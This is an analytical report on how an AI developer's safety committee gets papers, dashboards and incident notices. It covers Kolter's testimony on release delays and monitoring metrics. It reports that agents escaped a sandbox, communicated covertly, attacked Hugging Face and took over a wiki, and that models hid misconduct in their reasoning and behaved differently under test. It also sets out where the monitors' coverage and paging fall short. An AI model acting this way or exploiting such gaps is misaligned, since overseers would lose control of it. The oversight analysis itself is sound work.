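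In a well-run company, directors get their papers about a week before the meeting. Each paper has a cover sheet that states who wrote it and whether it is for decision, discussion or information. The label matters because directors who receive a paper on a new model "for information" may not realise that it is their only chance to object. Directors send written questions after reading the papers, and management answers them before the meeting where possible. The minutes record which documents the directors had, what they asked and what they decided.

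Governance rules vary in how precisely they set the timing of board papers. The UK Corporate Governance Code makes the chair responsible for ensuring that directors receive accurate, timely and clear information, but sets no deadline. India's Companies Act of 2013 is stricter, requiring at least seven days' notice of a board meeting, and the national standard for company secretaries applies the same period to the agenda and explanatory notes. A company can call a meeting at shorter notice for urgent business, but if no independent director attends, its decisions become final only once an independent director ratifies them.

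Neither set of rules binds OpenAI, which is subject to Delaware law. Delaware has no fixed period for board papers, but its courts have held directors liable for deciding too quickly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting. They had no advance notice of the subject and no documents to support the price, and relied mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. Delaware later let companies shield directors from paying damages in such cases, so directors now face less risk, but the case is still a useful example of a poor board briefing.

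OpenAI's 2024 announcement about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) promises briefings and reports but sets no deadline for them, although the company has accepted a fixed notice period for other decisions. In October 2025 it restructured under agreements with the Attorneys General of California and Delaware. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. The nonprofit board's written consent that defines the SSC's authority may contain a similar rule for model releases, but OpenAI has not published that document.

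### Why model releases strain this practice

A release packet is much harder to finish a week early than a company's annual accounts. The accounts cover a year that has already ended, but staff may still be testing and changing the model the packet describes.

Two press reports suggest that OpenAI has at times left little time for testing, let alone for reading the results. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

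These replies are plausible but incomplete. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week, so a shorter test period does not necessarily mean worse testing. But automation helps directors much less, because they still need time to understand the results. It is also less useful for finding problems that nobody thought to write a test for. Outside testers need time to look for those problems, and Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

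The Financial Times also reported that some tests covered earlier versions of a model rather than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. That may well be true, but directors should be able to see the evidence, including a list of the changes, so that they don't have to trust the people who want to launch.

Competition also puts pressure on dates. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, where Google was expected to present its own AI products. A launch timed around a rival's event is hard to delay by a week. This pressure should now matter less to the directors of OpenAI Group, because the restructuring agreements require them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Lost sales are therefore not a valid reason to shorten a safety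 review. OpenAI could still argue that a delay would harm the mission, for example by giving a less careful company the lead. If management makes that argument, it should do so on the cover sheet, where directors can challenge it.

#### When testing delayed a launch

Safety tests can also delay a launch. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, a few days before its planned launch. Altman said the team needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, said of the model, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. This is a strong reason to give directors more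 time before an open-weight release than before an ordinary one.

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of internal evaluations. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the planned delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

After a short delay, OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Under a seven-day rule, the SSC would have needed the papers by 27 August even if it met on the morning of the launch. OpenAI may have met that deadline, since it could have concluded well before its announcement that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. But it told the public only two days before the launch, which gave outsiders almost no time to raise any problem the directors had missed.

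### Zico Kolter's testimony

The best evidence on whether the SSC can slow a release is a November 2025 interview with its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

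Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. He added that "many other times" it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this "wound up actually causing a delay". He also said that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the trial transcript, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported the two formal requests in the same words.

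The two accounts make it fairly certain what Kolter said, but they do not independently confirm that it was true. He had an obvious interest in showing that his committee works. On the other hand, he was under oath, and the advocacy groups behind the report, which are not friendly to OpenAI, rely on his testimony when they count the company as compliant with its promise that the SSC can halt releases.

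If Kolter is right, the SSC has usually slowed releases by asking questions, and only rarely by using its formal power. A director who isn't sure that a model is unsafe can still ask for a missing result, and the launch waits until it arrives. This is much easier than voting to stop a product, especially for part-time directors who know less about the model than the people briefing them.

The same testimony suggests a problem with the timetable. A request for data delays a launch only if the answer arrives after the company could otherwise have released the model. So the requests came late, the data took a long time to produce, or the company had left little time between the review and the launch. Sending complete papers earlier would help with all three. Some of these delays may still have been reasonable, because a good question sometimes needs a new experiment.

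Kolter's statement that there was no pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee's authority, which would be very good news, or the SSC may only ever have asked for delays that cost the company little. Telling which is right would require knowing how long the delays lasted and what was at stake commercially.

None of that is public. In his quoted testimony, Kolter does not name the models, describe what was missing from the evidence, or say how long any delay lasted. It is also unclear whether the two formal requests came before or after his November 2025 interview, and whether one of them concerned the open-weight model. There is also no public figure for how many releases the SSC has reviewed. Two formal delays would suggest a demanding committee or badly prepared releases if the SSC had reviewed only five releases, but not if it had reviewed fifty.

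The most useful missing fact is what happened during the delays. If OpenAI strengthened a safeguard or found a new problem, the SSC's questions made the model safer. If staff only sent over an existing table, the delay was an administrative failure that an earlier deadline would have prevented. Not For Private Gain want OpenAI to use the annual public report required by the restructuring agreements to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. The company could probably do this without revealing anything sensitive, since one sentence on the reason for each delay and its length would be enough.

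### How one question can move a launch date

A made-up example shows how a notice period works. Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and freezes the version, meaning nobody may change the model or its safeguards without telling the committee. Staff spend two days on the papers and send them out on Wednesday 3 March. The committee meets seven days later, on 10 March, and the developer plans to launch on 12 March.

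On 5 March a director notices that the testers used only short conversations to measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests. She asks whether the model also refuses in long ones. Staff rerun the test with longer conversations and have the result three days later, on 8 March.

If the model does just as well, staff send the directors a one-page addition to the papers and the launch date stays the same. But suppose the model refuses much less often in long conversations. The developer retrains it to fix the problem, repeats the affected tests and has revised papers ready on 10 March. The committee has to decide whether the seven days start again.

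| | Rerun finds no problem | Developer changes the model and the clock restarts | Developer changes the model and the clock does not restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the version that will launch | 3 March, with an addition on 8 March | 10 March | 10 March |
| Committee meeting | 10 March | 17 March | 10 March |
| Launch | 12 March | 19 March | 12 March |
| Time to read about that version | Seven days | Seven days | A few hours at most |

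Restarting the directors' reading period delays the launch by a week. Without a restart, the launch stays on schedule, but the directors have spent their reading time on a model that has since been replaced. They would probably hear about the new one in an oral update at the start of the meeting, from people who have just spent two days trying to meet the launch date.

This matters even if the new version is safer in long conversations, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model that refuses more dangerous requests might also refuse legitimate ones, or become less honest about why it refuses. Later versions can be worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer in the example repeated only the tests it thought the change would affect, and the directors have had no time to ask whether it chose the right ones.

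The example also shows why seven days' notice is a sensible minimum. If a rerun takes three days and directors need a day to read the result, they have to request the rerun within three days of getting the papers. With four days' notice, they would have to request it on the day the papers arrived. With three, the rerun could not finish in time, and any serious question would delay the launch. A developer whose important tests take two weeks to repeat should either give longer notice or show the committee its test plan before testing begins.

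#### What counts as a material change

The clock should restart only for material changes, meaning those that could make any of the packet's main conclusions wrong. Retraining the model would almost always count, as would removing a safeguard or opening access to a much larger group of users. A new test result can also be material, even if the model stays the same. Fixing a typo or the app's layout would not count.

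Someone other than the manager responsible for the launch should decide about cases in between. The head of testing could make the first judgement, and the committee's chair could overrule it. Staff should send the chair a list of all changes since the freeze, including those they consider trivial, because otherwise the chair can't check what they left out.

The best argument against a restart rule is that it can discourage improvements. If fixing a flaw delays the release by a week, a manager under pressure may decide that the flaw is tolerable or plan to fix it after launch. A shorter restart would reduce this problem. For a narrow change that only strengthens a safeguard, the committee might accept a two-day restart and a repeat of the main safety tests. It should also require the papers to disclose any known flaw that management chose not to fix, so that leaving a flaw alone is no longer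 the easy way to keep the release date.

### Written papers and oral briefings

The briefings OpenAI has promised the SSC could be anything from a full set of papers to a conversation with slides. The format matters because each has different strengths.

Written papers let directors read at their own speed, check a number against an earlier report and show a difficult passage to an adviser. They also record what management claimed on a given date. If a safeguard fails six months later, the committee can check the papers to see whether anyone had warned it. After a purely oral briefing, people will remember different things, even if they are all sincere.

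Oral briefings are better than written reports for finding out how confident people are. A report might call a risk "low" because all the authors agreed or because they compromised on a word everyone could accept. A director can learn which by asking the head of testing what result would have changed her mind. Staff may also say things aloud that they would not put in writing, partly because written records can end up in court, as the emails, texts and depositions in *Musk v. Altman* will have reminded everyone at OpenAI.

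A committee should therefore insist on getting the evidence in papers and use the meeting mainly for questions. If management spends 50 minutes of a one-hour meeting presenting slides, directors have ten minutes for questions, the part that needs a meeting. It would be better to assume that everyone has read the papers and start with what has changed since they went out. The head of testing could then give the strongest case against release before the person who wants the launch speaks. Directors should also have some time with the testers without their managers in the room.

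A company can also send too many papers. In Lopatto and Field's account, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The SSC has only a few part-time members, so the staff can easily write more in a week than the committee can read. A 400-page packet that arrives seven days ahead would satisfy the rule but leave the committee uninformed.

The minutes should identify the exact model version the directors considered and list the documents they had, with dates. They should also record unanswered questions and any conditions on the approval. Lawyers often prefer brief minutes because a detailed record gives an opponent more to use. But minutes that record only that the committee "discussed the release" would not help the directors if they later had to show they had taken care.

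### Urgent fixes and shorter notice

Some decisions can't wait seven days. If users discover a way around a model's safeguards, or an attacker is exploiting a security flaw, the company should act within hours. A rule that made staff wait for a committee meeting would be dangerous, and they would soon ignore it.

This objection holds for measures that reduce risk. Staff should be able to withdraw a model, block a group of users or tighten a filter immediately and tell the committee afterwards. The objection is much weaker for releasing a model or restarting an activity that has gone wrong, because a company rarely faces an emergency that it can solve only by launching a new product.

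OpenAI's problems in July 2026 show why restarting deserves more caution than stopping. On 4 July, its agents crashed an internal server during cybersecurity evaluations. Not For Private Gain reports that the company patched the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and three days after losing it they found another way to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face. No one can know whether a committee would have spotted the danger, and staff did not understand the messages' significance at the time. But waiting a few more days to resume would have done very little harm compared with what followed.

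A new version of a model might both fix a serious flaw and add new abilities, and a company could describe almost any release as an urgent fix. Where possible, the developer should release the fix alone and put the new abilities through the normal process. If it can't separate them, the committee could borrow from the Indian rule and allow shorter notice only if an independent director agrees. The chair would record the reason, and the full committee would review the decision within a week and could reverse it.

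Directors can also save time by agreeing months earlier what results a model must achieve before release. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would develop a framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the SSC would approve. If the criteria are already settled, directors can spend the week before a release on whether the model met them and how good the tests were. Otherwise, they also have to decide that week what is safe enough, when the company already has a launch date in mind.

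## Dashboards and the metrics on them

A dashboard is a fixed set of indicators that a safety committee receives in the same form at every meeting. Directors can use it to see changes over time, such as whether staff respond to alerts more slowly than they did six months ago. A release packet can't show this because it describes one model at one moment.

A dashboard can also cover work that never leads to a release decision. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). A committee that received papers only before launches would have received none about that model.

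Very little is public about the dashboards that AI boards receive, and no developer appears to have published one. OpenAI has promised its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) regular reports but has not said which numbers they contain. Outsiders have only the figures in the company's public posts, and directors may see better figures, worse ones or none.

### Key risk and key control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), gives the clearest proposal for what to measure. It adapts two kinds of indicator from older industries. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, measure how dangerous the situation is. Key control indicators, such as the number of conversations a month that get past a model's refusals, measure how well the safeguards work.

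The framework pairs thresholds on risk indicators with thresholds on control indicators. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the company must reach the matching control threshold. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, the developer must protect it at security level 3, on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. This is supposed to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

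The 1% is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk the company decided in advance to accept. Any two of the three numbers determine the third. A company that wants a more capable model at the same level of risk needs better safeguards. If it can't build them, it has to pause development until it can, or admit it is accepting more risk. Campos and colleagues think holding back capability will often be the only real choice, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

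Directors need to see the two kinds of indicator side by side. If a model's refusal rate stayed at 90% for a year while its hacking ability doubled, a chart of refusals alone would look reassuring even though the company had become less safe.

The weak point is the link between a test score and real harm. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts over several rounds, for example to ask which tasks a model would have to master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. They acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods, so the 1% in their example would be an organised guess. It would still be useful, because directors can ask who made the guess and what would change it.

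For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a Critical threshold but no published safeguards standard to go with it. A dashboard with an empty cell next to "required safeguards" would have made the gap obvious months earlier.

### Seven indicators for a committee

A part-time committee can follow perhaps seven indicators properly. The selection below is a proposal, and no developer is known to use it. The first and sixth rows are mainly risk indicators, and the others measure controls.

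| Indicator | Definition | Unit | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to capability thresholds | Gap between the latest test score and the score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold | Percentage points, for each kind of risk | Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and scores can jump between tests |
| Share of activity monitored | Model activity that a monitor actually examined, divided by all activity in which models use tools | Percent | The company chooses what counts as "all" |
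| Time to detect | From the start of the misbehaviour to the first alert | Minutes: median and worst case | Misbehaviour that nobody detects has no time, so it drops out of the figure |
| Time to human response | From the first alert to the moment a person starts to investigate | Minutes: median and worst case | Opening an alert is different from understanding it |
| Time to stop | From the first alert to the moment the model can do nothing more | Minutes: median and worst case | Few real cases, so one drill or incident can dominate |
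| Open incidents by severity | Incidents that staff have not resolved, with the age of the oldest | Number and days | Better monitoring finds more incidents, and staff decide how severe each one is |
| Overdue safeguards | Promised safeguards that have passed their deadline | Number and days late | Managers can set easy deadlines or quietly move them |

Each row should give the current value, the values from the last four or five meetings, the threshold, and what the company must do if the value crosses it. It should also name one responsible person. Most of this information would already exist if the developer kept the risk register that Campos and colleagues recommend, a running list of every known risk with its owner, indicators and action plan.

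*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose two other metrics. The first is what proportion of changes to the systems that train new models are reviewed by a human expert, and the second is whether models typically run without human guidance for seconds, hours or days. Both would show a committee how much of the company's research now happens without close human supervision. The paper was written with regulators and the public in mind, but directors have at least as much use for these numbers.

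How often the committee gets a dashboard depends partly on how often it meets. Quarterly is a reasonable minimum, because California's SB-53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Capability scores need updating at least as often. Charnock and colleagues propose new benchmark results after every major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

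### OpenAI's figures from October and November 2026

OpenAI has published self-reported figures that correspond to several of these indicators. Most come from a 29 October 2026 post about how the company monitors its own models.

According to NDTV Profit, the system works in stages. Detectors called activation probes, which need little compute, first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the agent's account with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person.

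To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes staff would have had time to intervene. Business Today gives the same times, but both outlets relied on OpenAI's post, so this doesn't confirm them.

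The replay is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI built the new monitors after studying this incident, and a system should do well on a case that its designers know in detail. A replay also can't show whether tired staff would have taken the alert seriously at three in the morning.

In September, an OpenAI model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from it. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically. When it did not, there was confusion about whether it should have, and staff shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported.

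In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that all requests are refused if Control Room fails, which is the safe way to fail.

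These numbers are easy to confuse because each one starts and stops at a different point.

| Figure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | Agents first escape the sandbox | The security team gets an alert | Replay of a known incident |
| Within 15 minutes | A model reaches the internet | The monitors flag it | Real incident, September |
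| 3 minutes | The monitors flag it | A person starts to review | Real incident, September |
| About 2.5 hours | A person has acknowledged the alert | Staff shut the run down | Real incident, September |
| At most 35 seconds | Control Room receives a stop order | The model can produce no more output | Stated limit of the system |

The proposed indicator starts at the first alert because a clock that starts with the stop order leaves out any time people spend deciding. The company could truthfully put "time to stop: 35 seconds" on a dashboard, even though the long delay in September came between the alert and the shutdown. If the September alert had the highest priority, the company took about two hours longer than its own 30-minute limit for clearing an alert or pausing the activity.

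Measured detection time also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces the activity, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most important training runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, the AI reviewer checks at the end of each turn or when the agent condenses its earlier work. If an agent worked for three hours before either happened, something it did wrong in the first minute could go unnoticed for almost three hours and still be recorded as detected quickly. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would mostly fix this.

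Control Room's limit covers only the model's output. The surrounding program can keep running after the model stops, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, how often staff have used it, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The SSC should ask for all of these, and for the results of unannounced drills.

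#### How much activity the monitors cover

OpenAI's monitoring coverage has grown. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. By 18 November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

Monitoring coverage is harder to express as a percentage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted in August that OpenAI had not said what share of its total computing it monitored. Actual coverage can also be lower than intended. Outside reviewers found that about 10% of the internal Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. A dashboard should therefore count what the monitors examined, since a policy of monitoring everything would otherwise appear as 100% coverage.

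The most important missing number is the detection rate, the share of real problems that the monitors catch. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, so it must have estimates. It has said that monitors built on Sol catch significantly more problems than those built on two of its other models, but Diario TI found no rates in the post. Without a rate, directors can't tell whether a month with few alerts had few problems or whether the monitors missed them.

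### What a zero on a dashboard means

OpenAI's activation probes can miss problems, so the company also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the reviewer finds no problems in this sample for a month, reporting "undetected problems: 0" on the dashboard would be misleading, because the reviewer didn't check the other 95%.

If 60 problems had slipped past the probes, each with a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, the chance that all 60 stayed out would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So 60 is roughly the largest number that an empty sample can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of three gives the same answer. When a random sample contains no cases, the 95% upper bound is about three cases for a sample of that size. This sample covers 5% of the total, so the upper bound for the total is 3 divided by 0.05, or 60.

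If the reviewer finds two problems, the best estimate for all the activity is 2 divided by 0.05, or 40. This estimate is very uncertain because the count is so small. A standard 95% interval runs from about 5 to 145.

A rise from zero problems one month to two the next is weak evidence that anything got worse, though it would probably alarm a committee. If the true rate stayed the same and the two months' samples contained two problems in total, there would be a one-in-four chance that both fell in the second month. Directors should look for a pattern over several meetings, unless one of the two problems is serious enough to matter by itself.

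The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer misses nothing. If staff or software pick the 5% in a way that makes long or complicated sessions less likely to be included, the sample provides little evidence about them. If the reviewer catches only half of the problems in the sessions it reviews, the upper bound doubles to 120. If it can't recognise some kind of misbehaviour at all, finding none in the sample is no evidence that it is absent. This is a concern here because the reviewer is itself an AI model.

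The result also applies only to the month and activity OpenAI sampled. The company's most important training runs and its internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the 5% sample doesn't cover them.

A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. To bring the upper bound down from 60 to 10, OpenAI would have to review about 26% of the activity, roughly five times as much. OpenAI would probably do better to sample more heavily where an undetected problem could do the most damage, such as sessions with access to passwords or the company's infrastructure, and to report those results separately.

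A less misleading dashboard entry than "0" would be "0 found in a 5% random sample; reviewer catches 80% of planted problems; up to about 75 problems possible".

OpenAI has published a zero of this kind. In March 2026 it said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and that no real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, according to IT Brief Australia. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because its own testers were trying to provoke the model. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately.

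That last check is a good one, but its value depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten interactions and the monitor had caught all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such cases. Employees also tend to notice the more obvious problems, which a monitor is more likely to catch too. The zero covered only coding, and four months later the Hugging Face incident began in cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI was not monitoring.

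### How dashboards fail

#### Averages

Averages and medians can hide the one case that matters. If staff respond to 999 alerts in 10 minutes each and to one in 30 hours, the average response time is just under 12 minutes and the median is 10. Both look excellent, but 30 hours was enough time for the agents in July to get from their sandbox to another company's servers. The dashboard should always show the worst case next to the median, with a sentence on what happened.

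High-priority alerts at OpenAI typically reach staff within 15 minutes, but only where paging (the system that calls someone immediately) is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too common for the company to keep it on everywhere. Only alerts from its most advanced training have paging at all hours. Most other work has it only during office hours, and internal Codex traffic has none. An average response time that includes only alerts with paging would leave out the nights and weekends without it, when a slow response is most likely.

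A fast alert also helps only if someone acts on it, so the list of indicators includes the age of the oldest open incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs before the July breach, including an alert on 27 June.

#### Changing definitions

A metric on a dashboard can improve because someone changed how the company calculates it. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which had exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk. In April 2022 the bank changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, and the reported risk fell. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that the change had not reduced the actual risk.

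AI developers often have good reasons to change an indicator's definition. OpenAI's monitors now cover much more activity than in July, so the number of recorded incidents could rise even if the models behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. One of its solutions is to run each new model on the same set of past conversations. A committee could track the results on its dashboard as a consistent measure. For other indicators, staff should report the old and new versions together for at least two meetings and mark the date of the change on the chart.

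#### Targets

People who know that a number affects their careers will find ways to improve it, and the easiest way may not improve safety. If the committee tracks response times, staff can acknowledge alerts at once and investigate later, and if it tracks serious incidents, they can classify more incidents as moderate. Campos and colleagues warn that when managers at every level have incentives to report good news, senior leaders can end up with only a small fraction of the information they need.

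OpenAI's September guidelines increase this risk by tying managers' performance reviews to incidents. Holding managers responsible is reasonable, but then they shouldn't decide how severe an incident was. Someone in security or internal audit should do that, and the committee should read a few of the moderate cases to see whether it agrees.

AI models can respond to measurement in a similar way. OpenAI has found that if a model gets lower rewards in training when its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct and continue. So when a monitor flags something during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged. This keeps the monitor useful, but a drop in flags is good news only if the company has kept to this rule. The dashboard should mention any exception.

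#### Models that recognise tests

Several likely indicators come from tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

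If this holds more widely, test scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave. A director could reasonably conclude that one model is better behaved than another, but not that a model will ignore warnings in exactly 19% of real cases. Even the comparison might not hold for long, because newer models are better at noticing artificial details that earlier ones missed.

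According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress. A committee should see this recognition rate beside every score it affects. If the score improves while the recognition rate doubles, the improvement may not be real.

### What banking rules add

Banks have worked under detailed rules on risk reporting for more than a decade. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if another firm failed, because the figures were in separate systems that did not match. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually known as BCBS 239.

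The principles let each bank choose its own indicators but set standards for the reports. Staff must check the figures against the underlying data, and the reports must cover all significant risks and include forecasts as well as past results. Banks must also be able to report faster in a crisis. The board decides what information it needs and is supposed to tell management when the reports don't meet those needs. An AI safety committee could adopt nearly all of these practices without a law requiring them.

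The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles, but its November 2023 review found that only two of the 31 banks assessed fully complied with all of them. These banks had large budgets and regulators who could punish them, and they were mostly counting money, which is much easier than measuring whether a model is deceptive. An AI developer's first dashboard will therefore probably contain serious errors, so the committee should have someone outside the teams being measured check a few figures against the original logs each quarter.

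Banks can also express many of their risks in money, but there is no sensible way to add together hacking ability, slow responses and overdue safeguards. A committee should therefore be wary of a dashboard that combines them into a single green, amber or red rating, because a good score for response times could cancel out a dangerous rise in capability.

The rule about reporting faster in a crisis is the easiest to test. The chair of the SSC could ask on an ordinary day for an up-to-date dashboard by the next evening. If the staff need two weeks to produce it, the committee would be making decisions in a real emergency with old numbers.

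## How committees learn of incidents

A committee that relies on a dashboard scheduled for its quarterly meetings could wait almost three months to hear about an incident that happened the day after a meeting. An escalation rule is meant to prevent this delay by stating in writing which events staff must report to a higher body, and how soon. Without one, whoever learns of an incident first has to decide whether to tell the directors, and that person often has reasons not to.

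### The parts of an escalation rule

The rule has to define what counts as an event, and it works best if the definition depends on what the model did. Staff can often tell within minutes that a model has accessed a system without permission, but they may need weeks to find out how much harm this caused.

An episode at OpenAI in spring 2026 shows how much the definition of an incident matters. The company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it. OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*,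 the company treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intended, but handled the Hugging Face attack under its normal process for security incidents.

A rule that covered only security incidents would therefore have missed the wiki. OpenAI's other argument, that the behaviour was familiar, is a poor reason not to tell a committee. If agents keep doing something after the company knows about it, the directors should hear that the problem continues.

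Someone on duty who does not run the affected project should also give the event a provisional severity grade. If nobody knows yet whether a model got outside the company's systems, the event should count as serious until someone finds out. The rule should name a post and a deputy, since people leave. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack.

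The deadline for notifying the committee could run from the first alert, from when someone grades the event, or from the end of the investigation. If it runs from the first alert, the committee will receive some false alarms. The later starting points avoid most of these, but they let the company delay the notice by taking longer over the grading or the investigation.

Staff should send the notice directly to the committee's chair and a named deputy. If it must go through the chief executive, the committee again depends on one person's account.

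The first notice can be half a page. It should cover what staff saw and when, which model was involved, whether that model is still running, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, what staff have done so far, and what they don't know. It should also name the person who will decide what happens next. The cause can be explained later. Some of the notice will turn out to be wrong, so the company should make clear that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake. Otherwise, staff will hold the notice back until they are certain.

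### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. The plan sets out how to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is, and which "appropriate internal teams" to notify. Response teams contain the problem, look for its root cause, and may write a retrospective.

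OpenAI's description sets no internal deadline for any of this and does not mention notifying the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC appears only later, as one of two bodies that see material changes to the framework itself. The other is the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of EU law. The framework only summarises the full plan, which may well include deadlines and a reporting line to the directors. But the public text commits OpenAI to meeting regulators' deadlines without making a comparable commitment to its own board.

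On 16 September 2026, OpenAI added a voluntary process for telling the public about misalignment, announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation.

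OpenAI puts complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, on a slower track with no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The lack of a timetable is understandable for public disclosure, because another company may need time to fix the flaws that the agents used. It would be a bad model for telling a committee, since the worst incidents would have no deadline. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and a committee should insist on getting such a notice.

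The targets would still be a big improvement on past practice. OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it had discovered one of them on 9 August, another on 9 July and others on 25 May. It therefore published them 38, 69 and 114 days after discovering them. OpenAI also said that the six were not all the cases it knew about.

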